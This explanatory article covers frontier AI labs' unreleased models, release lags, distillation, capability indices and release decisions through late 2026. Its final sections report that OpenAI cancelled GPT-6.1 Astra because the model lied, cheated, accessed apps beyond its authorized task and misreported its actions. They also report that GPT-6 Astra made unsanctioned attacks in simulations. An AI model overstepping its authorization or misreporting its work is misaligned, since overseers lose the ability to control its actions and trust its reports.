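# Competition among frontier AI labs and what outsiders can know about their unreleased models

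## How a model gets from training to the public

Frontier AI labs are companies that train artificial intelligence models that are among the most capable of their time. The best known are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Their main products are large language models, which are programs with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. These programs take in text, images and code and produce answers, software or actions on a computer. People use them through applications such as Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini, or through an API, an interface that lets other companies' software send requests to the model. Either way, the model usually stays on computers that the company controls. The company chooses which models to make available to the public, and it nearly always has others that it hasn't released.

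The labs compete for customers, researchers and computing power, and each watches what the others release. They would most like to know how good their rivals' unreleased models are, but that is harder to observe. An unreleased model exists inside a company and is not available to the public, whether or not it ever will be.

At the start of December 2026, the strongest public models are Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon, all released in November. Their order depends on the test. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa et al., 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first on a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule) that covers fields such as chip design, finance and biology, but finds it bad at software engineering. The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked it second on its index, and found Gemini 4 Neon only slightly better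 than Google's previous model. Models from Meta and xAI in the United States, and from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot in China, are somewhat behind these.

### From a training run to a product

Companies disclose the path of any one model only in pieces, but the pieces fit together into a typical course.

Development begins with pretraining. The company takes a network whose parameters are random numbers, feeds it an enormous body of text, and has it predict each next token (a word or part of a word). After each batch, an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to make the correct tokens more probable. Engineers track the average error, called the pretraining loss, as it falls over a run that occupies many thousands of chips for weeks or months. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (AI Frontiers, 2025) put the cost of a frontier training run at close to $1 billion. At this stage, mostly the staff working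 on the model know it exists, and perhaps some suppliers of chips and data centers. Rivals would benefit from knowing, and *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) counts early knowledge of a new pretraining run among the business secrets that a company risks when it discloses details of its internal models.

A pretrained model continues text fluently but does not reliably do what a user asks, so the company post-trains it. The company first trains the model on examples of good answers, then applies reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts many tasks, such as programming problems with automatic tests, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. Much of a modern coding agent's skill and much of its behavior, including what it refuses to do, come from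 post-training. More people know about the model by this stage, because other teams have to build the tasks, write the graders and test for safety.

Throughout both phases, the company saves copies of the parameters, called checkpoints or snapshots. A checkpoint may write better code than its predecessor but be less honest about its mistakes. The company has to choose which checkpoint to train further and which to release, so for some months "the model" is several candidates. This makes rumors about unreleased models harder to interpret, since an impressive leaked score may belong to a checkpoint that is never released.

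Companies can begin using a model internally before its training ends. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026) notes that Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 describes "provisional internal use" of several snapshots during late-stage training, with increasing uptake. A system card is the document a company publishes with a model to report its tests and safeguards. Pistillo found similar signs for Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. GPT-4 spent six months inside OpenAI in 2022 and 2023 before its release. Companies may also test a model before giving it to their own staff. According to Charnock and colleagues, Anthropic set aside 24 hours to stress-test the alignment of Claude Mythos Preview, a spring 2026 model, before deploying it widely inside the company. Alignment means whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Staff later reported an average fourfold gain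 in productivity. After wide internal deployment, a large part of the workforce may know the model well. Some regulators learn about such use in outline, because California's law SB 53 requires large developers to submit quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from it.

Outside testers are the first people involved who do not work for the company. They include the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body; its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute; and METR, an independent organization that measures what AI agents can do and what risks they pose. For a risk report METR published in May 2026, four companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) let it examine the strongest models they had in house. Charnock and colleagues describe this as the first assessment of internal deployment to span several companies. These testers usually work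 under confidentiality agreements, so a few outsiders know about the model but cannot talk about it freely.

A limited release may come next, with access only for selected customers or institutions. Everyone can now know that the model exists, but few can try it. This stage can be very short. OpenAI offered GPT-6 Astra to some organizations on the first day and promised it to all paying ChatGPT users within days, according to its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*. A model can also stay at this stage. Linford (2026), in *Anthropic opens Fable 5.2 as checkable proof reshapes trust*, reports that Anthropic put Fable 5.2 on all its paid plans and the API but kept Mythos 5.2, a twin without the same safeguards, for vetted groups.

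Once a model is public, anyone who pays (and sometimes anyone at all) can use it, and independent testers can check the company's figures against their own. The release lag, which is the time between a model's first use inside the company and its public release, is typically some months. The company can later withdraw the model if it has kept the parameters to itself. In June 2026, during a dispute with the US government, Anthropic removed access to Fable and Mythos for all users, as the newsletter *DiffusionGemma breaks 1,000 tokens/second* reported. The developer of an open-weight model can't withdraw it in this way, because anyone can download the parameters.

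### Distillation

The model that a company releases may not be the largest one it trained. In distillation, a company trains one model, usually a smaller one, on the outputs of another. The larger "teacher" answers many prompts, often showing its reasoning, and the "student" learns to produce the same answers. The student can also learn to match the probabilities that the teacher gives to every possible next token, which carry more information than the chosen token alone. The student is usually somewhat weaker than its teacher but much stronger than a model of the same size trained without one.

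Meta gave an unusually open example in April 2025, when it said it had distilled Llama 4 Maverick, which it released, from Llama 4 Behemoth, which it only previewed. Maverick uses 17 billion parameters for each token and Behemoth uses 288 billion, so Behemoth needs roughly 17 times as much computation per token. A company that serves the larger model to millions of people pays for that extra computation on every answer. If the company uses the model only internally, to produce training data and help with research, it pays the difference far less often, and the model can be worth its cost even if no customer ever uses it.

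Outsiders therefore cannot be sure from a public model's price, speed and test scores whether it was derived from a larger one. Companies sometimes disclose how their models are related. OpenAI described GPT-5.4 mini and nano as smaller, faster variants of its flagship, but the flagship was also on sale. Charnock and colleagues want companies to disclose whether their internal models are related to their public ones, through distillation or otherwise. Part of their reason is that behaviors can pass between models along with skills, so a fault in an unreleased teacher model may appear in products whose buyers have never heard of that model.

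### Unreleased models, internal deployment and blocked abilities

Much of the literature treats internal deployment and unreleased models as one subject. Pistillo, following earlier authors, uses "internal deployment" for a company's decision to use a model only within the company. Charnock and colleagues reject that definition. They call a model internally deployed if it does privileged tasks inside the lab, whether or not customers can also use it. These tasks are AI research, generating training data, evaluating other models, and maintaining the systems used for development. If a model inserts a flaw into its successor's training code, the harm is the same whether or not the public has access to the model. They keep the term "unreleased model" for a model that only the developer, or almost only the developer, can access. The special worry about unreleased models is that outsiders cannot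 judge how capable they are, or therefore what a thief could do with them.

The wider definition of internal deployment, which includes a company's use of models it has already released, seems better because internal use doesn't depend on a model being secret. OpenAI's researchers, for example, used Codex, a coding agent also available to customers, to monitor and debug a training run. Nor does keeping a model unreleased show that the company is using it. In August 2025, OpenAI had a mathematics model that had performed at gold-medal level on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad and that, according to AI Frontiers, it would not release for months. Outsiders could not tell from that result whether OpenAI's staff were using the model for their daily work. In practice, unreleased models and internally used models overlap a lot, since a company with an exclusive model will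 very likely use it, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

A lab can also release a model with some of its abilities blocked. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it added programs called classifiers that screen requests and send some of them to an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic said this happens in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and Artificial Analysis saw it on 2% of the tasks in one of its benchmarks. The classifiers block some tests entirely. Fable has no score on Program Bench for this reason, while Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* lists scores of 84% to 93% for Mythos 5. An observer could mistake Fable's missing score for a lack of skill, and Mythos for a more advanced generation, when the difference comes from the classifiers rather than from training.

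Anthropic planned a safeguard for Fable 5 that would have quietly lowered the model's performance for researchers who used it to develop competing AI. Users can normally notice a filter, but they might not have noticed this safeguard. Anthropic dropped the plan after controversy. If the plan had gone ahead, rivals testing Fable 5 on AI research might well have underrated the model, even though they were free to buy it.

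### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Comparing models across companies and years requires a common scale. A single benchmark cannot provide one because it stops distinguishing the best models once they all score near 100%. The research group Epoch AI therefore combines 41 benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), using a method from educational testing for comparing students who took different exams.

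Each model $m$ gets a capability $C_m$, which is its ECI score. Each benchmark $b$ gets a difficulty $D_b$ and a slope $\alpha_b$. The expected score of the model on the benchmark, as a fraction of full marks, is then

$$\text{score}(m,b)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b\,(C_m-D_b)}}.$$

A model whose capability equals the difficulty should get 50%. The slope governs how fast the score rises around that point.

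The procedure estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, choosing values that fit the whole table of known results. Suppose models A and B score 70% and 50% on benchmark X, and only A takes benchmark Y, where it scores 30%. The scores on X suggest that B is less capable than A, and A's two scores suggest that Y is harder than X. The procedure can then estimate how B would do on Y. Overlaps like this across many models make it possible to place old and new systems on one scale. The scale's zero point and unit are arbitrary, so Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150.

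Epoch AI illustrates the slope with two benchmarks of equal difficulty, 145.4. A model with an ECI of 150 should score 59% on WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08, and 72% on ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21. Under the same formula, models with ECIs of 169 and 174 have expected scores of about 87% and 91% on WeirdML, but both exceed 99% on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI therefore separated the models of 2025 very well but can barely distinguish those of late 2026.

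OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem at length before answering) in September 2024. Epoch AI estimates that the top score on its index has risen by about 14 points a year since then, or one point about every 26 days, compared with 6 points a year for earlier models. The estimate comes from a straight line fitted to 13 models, each of which held the record when it came out. When Epoch AI launched the index, it observed that a 5-point rise corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes half the time.

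The latest top scores are above Epoch AI's trend, which was fitted in September and projected 168 for mid-November, with a 90% range from about 164 to 174. Epoch AI's newsletter of November 11, 2026 gave Claude Fable 5.2 a record 174, at the upper edge of that range, and GPT-6 Astra, the previous leader, 169. Days later, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, put GPT-6.2 Astra roughly level with Fable 5.2. Some of the excess over the trend may not be progress, because Epoch AI refits the entire index as results come in, and a model's score can change even when the model doesn't. GPT-6 Astra, for example, was at 166 in an earlier analysis, Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*.

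A single score also hides differences between a model's abilities. In Lee's breakdown, GPT-6 Astra led overall and in mathematics but trailed Claude Fable 5.1 by three points in software engineering. Developers can tune their models to well-known benchmarks, which inflates the index, and a high score does not guarantee useful work. When Hong tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's office, none of them, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the group's standard for an employee.

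The most important restriction for hidden models is the need for benchmark results. Epoch AI scores a model only if it has results on at least four benchmarks in the range where they are informative, so a model has no ECI if its company publishes nothing about it. Anthropic keeps an internal version, the AECI, which can cover models the public has never used, but its scores are not interchangeable with the public ones.

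## What it means for an unreleased model to be ahead

When someone says that a lab's unreleased model is "months ahead" of its public one, they may mean a date, a score, or a score converted into time. These measures often give different results, so it helps to distinguish them.

The release lag, usually counted in weeks, measures how long a lab's employees had a model before the public did, but not how good the model was. Nobody knows the lag until the model is released, and models that are never released don't have one.

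The capability gap is the difference in measured ability between a company's best unreleased model and its best public one, in points on a common scale such as the ECI. Each measurement applies only to a single date, because the gap can drop to zero when the company releases a model and grows again as the next one improves in training.

The third measure divides the capability gap by the rate at which the best scores have been rising:

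$$\text{gap in time}=\frac{C_{\text{unreleased}}-C_{\text{public}}}{\text{points gained per year}}.$$

Dividing a gap in scores by the usual rate of improvement gives the time that ordinary progress would take to cover it. Time is easier to grasp than points, but the estimate includes any error in the scores as well as the error in the trend. It also doesn't predict when a rival will catch up, because that depends on the rival's current level and its own rate of improvement.

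In a hypothetical example, Company A uses a new model internally for 20 weeks before releasing it, and the model is 2 points better than its public predecessor. Company B releases its new model after only 3 weeks, but the model is 6 points better. B therefore has three times A's capability gap despite a much shorter release lag. At 14 points a year, roughly the pace of the public ECI since September 2024, A's lead equals about seven weeks of progress and B's about five months. At 6 points a year, the pace Epoch AI found before reasoning models, B's lead would equal a full year.

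### Model 2

The best documented real case is in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which periodically assesses the risks of all the company's relevant models, including unreleased ones. The August 14 edition disclosed two unreleased models. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, Model 1 was broadly similar to Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, and Anthropic did not expect to deploy it widely, even internally. Model 2 was somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. Staff used it "heavily", and SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) lists the uses as writing software, generating training data and automating other engineering work.

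Anthropic had no plans to release Model 2. It told the reporters of Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* that it trains many exploratory versions without intending to release them, and that Model 2 was one of these. (Its possible reasons for keeping the model in house are a separate matter.)

Anthropic called Model 2 a "noticeable improvement" on Mythos 5 for many internal tasks, though a smaller jump than the one from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. Mowshowitz takes the comparison to suggest that Model 2 was several releases ahead for internal purposes. That seems too strong, because the earlier jump was very large and knowing that the new one was smaller only sets an upper limit on its size.

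There are also numbers, on two scales: the AECI and CoBench, a set of real problems from Anthropic's own research and development.

| Model | Status in mid-July 2026 | AECI | CoBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos Preview | Limited release | 158.91 | 54.8% |
| Mythos 5 | Limited release, with a public twin, Fable 5 | 161.29 | 50.3% |
| Model 2 | Unreleased | 162.79 | 62.8% |

The press got the exact AECI scores second-hand. 新智元, a Chinese technology outlet, credits them to an online commenter called prinz in *Anthropic自曝“私藏核武器”，Model 2比Mythos 5更强* (2026). Mowshowitz gives the same 1.5-point difference between Model 2 and Mythos 5. One day after publishing its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, Anthropic changed the wording to clear up confusion between the AECI, its "internal fork", and the public ECI leaderboard.

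Mythos 5 can stand in for the best public model here, because Fable 5 differs from it in safeguards rather than in training. The capability gap on the AECI is then 162.79 − 161.29 = 1.50 points. Anthropic's earlier trend was 13.6 points a year, and its later trend was 29. Dividing by each gives

$$\frac{1.50}{13.6}\approx 0.110\ \text{years}\approx 5.8\ \text{weeks},\qquad \frac{1.50}{29}\approx 0.052\ \text{years}\approx 2.7\ \text{weeks}.$$

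So Model 2 was about six weeks ahead at the old pace or three weeks ahead at the new one. Mowshowitz's estimate of about a month falls in between.

The right divisor depends on whether Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed by July, and Anthropic and METR disagree about a closely related question. Anthropic treats progress at twice the pace from before AI sped up the work as a warning threshold, and it judged in August that it had not reached that threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the July models had crossed it, although METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from them were low. METR later estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) reports a range of 1.3 to 3 times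 around that estimate. If the old trend is sped up by those factors, 1.5 points corresponds to between two and four and a half weeks.

The two Mythos scores allow a crude check. Mythos Preview's system card is dated April 7, and METR published its evaluation of Mythos 5 on June 9. The AECI rose 2.38 points over those nine weeks, or about 13.8 points a year, which matches the old trend rather than the new one. But this is weak evidence, because it rests on two uncertain scores and leaves out the big jump to Mythos Preview just before.

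The 1.5-point figure is uncertain because it came from limited data and had wide error bars, 吕 (2026) reported in *国产模型紧追，Anthropic IPO前“自曝”新模型与安全事故*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. With a hypothetical error of one point in either direction, the lead at the old pace could be anything from two to ten weeks. Incomplete testing is probably common for models like this one, because a company has less reason to run many tests on a model it doesn't plan to sell. By contrast, when Anthropic was preparing to release Mythos 5.1, it gave METR the model's scores on 212 benchmarks, according to METR (2026).

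The Risk Report was also out of date when it appeared, because it described the situation as of July 15 and Anthropic published it 30 days later. At 13.6 points a year, a lab gains about 1.1 points in 30 days, and at 29 points a year it gains about 2.4. On the faster trend, Anthropic's best model could have improved by more than the reported gap before any outsider read about that gap.

Publicly available models also caught up quickly. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on September 1, almost seven weeks after the cut-off date, and even the slower trend predicts a gain of 1.8 points in that time. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and its twin, Mythos 5.1, calls them the company's "latest and most capable" model. Taken literally, that ranks them above Model 2, although a company may well leave exploratory models out of such a ranking. Either way, the lead that Anthropic disclosed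 in August had probably shrunk a lot by early September, unless the company had an even better unreleased model by then.

### Why CoBench shows a larger lead

Model 2 beat Mythos 5 by 12.5 percentage points on CoBench, which has 449 problems according to 吕's article. That looks like a much bigger lead than 1.5 points on the AECI.

Some of the contrast comes from the units. A percentage point on one test and a point on an index are different things, but the formula behind the ECI can translate one into the other. If a benchmark has slope $\alpha$, the difference in capability implied by two scores is the difference in their log-odds divided by $\alpha$:

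$$C_{\text{Model 2}}-C_{\text{Mythos 5}}=\frac{1}{\alpha}\left(\ln\frac{0.628}{0.372}-\ln\frac{0.503}{0.497}\right)\approx\frac{0.51}{\alpha}.$$

The slopes of two public benchmarks give a rough range for the CoBench lead, assuming that a point on the AECI equals about a point on the ECI. With ARC-AGI's slope of 0.21, the lead comes to 2.4 points, or about nine weeks at the old pace. With WeirdML's slope of 0.08, it comes to 6.4 points, or more than five months. CoBench still shows the larger lead, but that lead is much less certain than the raw percentages suggest.

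Mythos 5 has the odd result in the table. It scored 2.38 points higher than Mythos Preview on the AECI but 4.5 percentage points lower on CoBench. If Mythos Preview is the starting point instead, Model 2's result is close to what the formula predicts. Model 2 is 3.88 AECI points better than Mythos Preview, so with a slope of 0.08 the formula predicts a CoBench score of 62.3%, and the actual score was 62.8%. This suggests that the two measures disagree more because Mythos 5 did badly on CoBench than because Model 2 did exceptionally well.

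Chance could explain part of Mythos 5's result. With one attempt at each of 449 problems, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 2.4 percentage points, and the difference between two such scores has a standard error of about 3.3. A drop of 4.5 points could therefore easily be due to chance, but a lead of 12.5 points is nearly four standard errors and very unlikely to be luck. Repeating the attempts or comparing results problem by problem would reduce these errors.

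Mythos 5 may also have a real weakness. Before its release, METR (2026) ran it on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, and it generally beat an early version of Mythos Preview. But on a more open-ended research task, Mythos 5 made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritize. Problems taken from a lab's daily research might well expose that weakness more than standard benchmarks do, though this is a guess about what CoBench contains.

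AECI and CoBench also measure different things. AECI combines many benchmarks, so it barely moves when a model improves greatly in one area but stays level or slips in others. 新智元 describes Model 2 as stronger than Mythos 5 in some areas and weaker in others. Mowshowitz guesses that Anthropic deliberately didn't give Model 2 a broad set of general skills because it had a narrower purpose. If so, its AECI score understates its value to the people who used it. CoBench is the better guide to how much an unreleased model helps a lab do AI research, but a poor guide to how far the public is behind in law, medicine or languages. One company's choices can also distort CoBench more easily, since Anthropic could have trained Model 2 on work that resembles the test.

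Even at 62.8%, Model 2 was about 22 points below the 85% mark that Anthropic uses for comparison. Press accounts differ on what this mark means. 新智元 calls it the success rate of Anthropic's human researchers on the same problems, but 吕 calls it the minimum Anthropic would expect from a system able to replace its technical staff. Anthropic said its models had not yet replaced its research scientists and engineers, especially the more senior ones.

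Anthropic also admitted that its most concrete task-based evaluations no longer capture gains in capability. This affects every attempt to measure a hidden lead by test scores. When two models both pass nearly everything in a test, their scores are almost the same, even if one is much better at harder work.

### Release lags on record

The best-known release lag is still the six months OpenAI held GPT-4 before releasing it, but that was in 2022 and 2023. At the pace of that time, models gained about 3 points in six months. They would gain 7 at a rate of 14 points a year, and more than 14 at Anthropic's later trend, measured on its own scale. A lab that held back a model for six months today would either have a much larger lead or see rivals overtake the model before its release.

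More recent lags appear to be shorter. Staff are usually said to have started using Mythos Preview six weeks or more before its announcement on April 7, 2026, which would mean late February at the latest. But the model got only a limited release. Most people had to wait until June, more than three months after staff began using Mythos Preview, and they then got a newer model, Fable 5. Mythos Preview's six weeks are therefore not a release lag under the strict definition, which counts the time until public release.

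The documents give only a range for how long Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 existed before release. METR had access to Mythos 5.1 for 10 business days before the September 1 release, so a working version existed at least two weeks earlier. The system card gives June 2026 as the knowledge cutoff, when the model's training data end. The finished model can't be older than its data, so it existed for at most about three months before release. Anthropic's staff clearly used it during that period. The system card reports misbehavior in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions (individual responses from the model), so Anthropic must have monitored more than 10,000 to find even one case.

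Model 2 has no release lag, but its beginnings can be roughly dated. In the June system card for Mythos 5, Anthropic called the model the most capable it had ever trained. By July 15, Model 2 was better and in heavy use. Taken at face value, the two statements mean that Model 2 overtook Mythos 5 within about five weeks of Mythos 5's release. Model 2 could have existed earlier in a weaker form, since Anthropic may not have counted a model still in training.

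Every release lag depends on the start date chosen, because staff may work with several checkpoints before the final one exists. Suppose a few engineers start using an early checkpoint on January 10. The company opens a better one to all its staff on February 7, finishes the final one on April 4, and releases it on April 18. The release lag is 14 weeks from the first use of any checkpoint, 10 weeks from wide internal deployment, and 2 weeks from the first possible use of the version that customers get. A company could quote the 14-week figure to seem careful or the 2-week figure to seem open.

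The capability gap also depends on which checkpoint is used. METR's comparison of Mythos 5 with Mythos Preview used an early checkpoint of the older model, which may have been weaker than the version Anthropic released. Results in the Mythos 5.1 system card, by contrast, come from the final snapshots unless otherwise stated. If an outsider combines those scores with the date employees first used any version, the company will seem to have had the finished model's abilities from that date, although its staff were probably using something weaker for most of the period.

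## Do companies release the best they have?

Model 2 was only slightly ahead on Anthropic's index, but it is one model at one company. Some people argue on commercial grounds that the capability gap must be small at every lab.

According to this argument, several labs are within months of each other, so whichever has the best model will soon lose that position. An unreleased model brings in no subscriptions or API fees, and it wins no customers who might stay for the next version. Each week of delay uses up time in which the company could have sold the best model in the world, and brings little in return. Executives know this and have investors to satisfy, so they release models about as soon as they are ready. If the argument is right, the best public models should be nearly the best that exist.

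Whether a company releases its best model depends a lot on how close its rivals are. Suppose a lab has a model 3 ECI points better than anyone else's, and its rivals gain 14 points a year. The lead will last about 11 weeks. If the lab spends 8 of them on extra testing, it has only 3 weeks left to sell the best model. With a 14-point lead, it would have a year, and the 8 weeks would matter much less.

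Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) found support for this view when they interviewed 25 researchers from frontier labs, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. One of them, a startup founder, thought people overrate the chance that labs will keep their best models secret. The founder said that labs have to raise about $20 billion every year, so they need to show investors growing revenue, and "Holding a model back is expensive." A researcher at a frontier lab said that labs know very little about most fields other than AI, so they would gain more by selling their models to people who work in those fields than by trying to do everything themselves.

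The companies describe similar incentives. OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026) lists revenue, feedback from real use and a better view of demand as the benefits of wide adoption. A much weaker source, the 2025 forum thread *OpenAI staff member verifies that current public models are nearly cutting-edge technology*, relays the employee's remark second-hand. One commenter asked "why would they hold back their best tech for months" with competitors so close. Even if the employee was right, the remark is too old to establish whether the same is true in 2026.

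Events in November 2026 support the premise that rivals are close. Claude Fable 5.2 led GPT-6 Astra by 5 points on the ECI, which is more than four months of progress at the usual pace, but GPT-6.2 Astra erased that lead within days. If Anthropic had held Fable 5.2 back for a few more weeks, it might never have had the top public model. Cheaper competitors add to the pressure to release. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judged in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that the open models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding and agentic tasks that had brought Anthropic's annualized revenue to more than $65 billion.

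But the same events show that competition can shorten release lags without keeping the capability gap small. Just before OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, its best public model was about 5 points worse. OpenAI was competing hard, yet its gap was briefly about three times the one Anthropic reported for Model 2, though the two gaps were measured on different scales.

### What an unreleased model can earn

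The premise that an unreleased model earns nothing is the easiest to dispute, because a lab can use the model to write code, run experiments and generate training data, as Anthropic did with Model 2, and so finish its next product sooner. In 12 of the 25 interviews, participants suggested that labs would keep research-capable models to themselves to preserve a competitive advantage. AI Frontiers likewise asked in 2025 why a company would give competitors tools that could speed up their research. Google already had an internal-only coding assistant, Gemini for Google, which it had trained on its proprietary data.

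A company can use a model internally without keeping it secret, though. It can copy the model's parameters to as many computers as it has, so its researchers lose nothing directly when customers use the model too. Anthropic's staff can work with Mythos 5 while customers pay for Fable 5. A model's value for research is a reason to withhold it only if the company has too few chips to serve both its researchers and customers, or if selling the model would help rivals catch up.

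The shortage of chips came up in 10 interviews. A former frontier lab researcher estimated that $100,000 of computing might be worth $1,000,000 in AI researchers' salaries. If customers would pay $250,000 for the answers the same chips could produce, the lab would gain four times as much by using the chips itself. It presumably couldn't get that return on every chip, because it would do the most valuable experiments first. Once another $100,000 of internal computing is worth less than $250,000, the lab gains more by selling the rest. A shortage of chips therefore explains high prices and usage limits better than it explains complete secrecy.

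The exception is a model so large that customers won't pay what each answer costs to produce. One PhD student in the study expected labs to train such models but never release them, partly because of the cost and partly because rivals could distill them. Instead, the student expected, "they will distill it themselves to their cheaper models". Revenue from those models would then pay for the unreleased one.

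Past releases offer only limited evidence of how often computing costs affect release decisions. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a report from the research organization GovAI, covers 375 releases by Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between June 2018 and May 2026. The report lists 68 cases in which a company delayed a model in the EU or UK or never released it there. It tentatively attributes 56 of these to regulation, mainly of personal data. Only nine had other main causes, such as limited computing power, missing language support or an unfinished product. This suggests that limited computing power rarely keeps a finished product out of one market. But the report compares Europe with the United States, so its data would not include a model that was too expensive to release anywhere.

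A stronger reason for secrecy is that rivals can copy a public model. They can train on its outputs or use it for their own research. Concerns of this kind came up in six interviews. In three interviews, participants doubted that secrecy would work for long, since employees change jobs, spies steal information and other labs discover the same methods. A company can also try to sell a model while withholding the model's help with AI research, as Anthropic planned to do with Fable 5.

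### What researchers expected

Field and colleagues asked whether companies would publicly release AI systems that can contribute meaningfully to the development of frontier models. Of the 20 participants who clearly addressed the question, half expected companies to keep such systems internal and 20% expected public release. The other six gave more nuanced answers, and three of them thought it would vary by company. (The abstract has a higher figure, 17 of 25, for the looser expectation that companies or governments would increasingly reserve systems with advanced coding or research skills for themselves.)

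These percentages are weak evidence about AI researchers in general. Only 25 of the 182 people invited agreed to take part, and ten of those 25 came through personal connections and referrals. Claude, an AI model, sorted the participants' answers into categories. The reasons they gave are more useful, though mixed. Financial pressure to release came up in 10 interviews, almost as many as competitive advantage.

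So far, the majority's prediction looks too strong. The public could buy Fable 5 only about two months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, which had already sped up the work of Anthropic's own staff. Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra are almost certainly research-capable by the study's broad definition. Model 2 fits the prediction better, but it is an exception among the models outsiders know about, most of which have been released.

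In seven interviews, participants expected governments to prevent companies from keeping such systems to themselves. One said "the FBI would raid them". The US government intervened in 2026, but it stopped releases instead.

### The June 2026 withdrawal

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both models late that day, Kahn (2026) reported for Fortune. The order applied to foreigners living in the United States and to Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). Because the order took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to separate its users by nationality in time, it cut off everyone.

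The department lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. Cyber Security News reported in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) that the standoff lasted 18 days. During that time, the gap between Anthropic's best model and the best it offered the public was larger than before, although Anthropic had a finished product and wanted to sell it. The commercial argument assumes that the company decides whether to release a model, but in this case the department decided.

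EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026) quotes Anthropic's view that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent and fair legal process. The US government also restricted the public release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. The GovAI report found no delays in the EU or UK for models publicly released in the first five months of 2026, and it suggests that American security concerns may now be a greater barrier for Europeans than regulation.

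### OpenAI's delays and GPT-6.1 Astra

Companies also set their own rules for releasing models. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires the company to sufficiently reduce the risks of a model with a "High" level of a dangerous capability before deploying it. For a "Critical" level, it also requires safeguards during development. OpenAI can rewrite this policy, so its behavior when the policy hurts its business is better evidence of what it will hold back than the text is.

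OpenAI soon faced such a case with its upcoming model Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that on August 7, 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had critical hacking abilities. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, and the new security requirements had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". According to its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, less than four weeks after the first warning.

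Days before the August announcement, Anthropic had insisted that its safety measures were good enough that it didn't need to slow down. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) pointed out that this might put the companies on different release schedules while both were preparing to go public. The two companies made different decisions under much the same commercial pressure, so that pressure alone can't determine when a model comes out.

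GPT-6.1 Astra is a harder case for the commercial argument, because OpenAI cancelled its release, which had been planned for October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) describes the expected improvement over GPT-6 Astra as major, especially on tasks done without human help. On September 28, after a report in the Wall Street Journal, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). According to *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Kanchwala, 2026), the model had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within its authorized task and one of whether it reported its actions properly.

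The decision to scrap Astra 6.1 hurt OpenAI. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, notes that users promised to switch to Anthropic's models and that the news came the day before DevDay, OpenAI's event for developers. Jackson expected some people to dismiss the decision as a publicity stunt, but thought this was unlikely to be the whole story, partly because investors seemed to be reacting badly to talk of unsafe models.

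A company that cared only about profit might still have shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. An agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work is a bad product, and a serious accident could cost more than a few months of sales. OpenAI's standard also allows some misbehavior. On the day of the announcement, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra, which was already on sale, made unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

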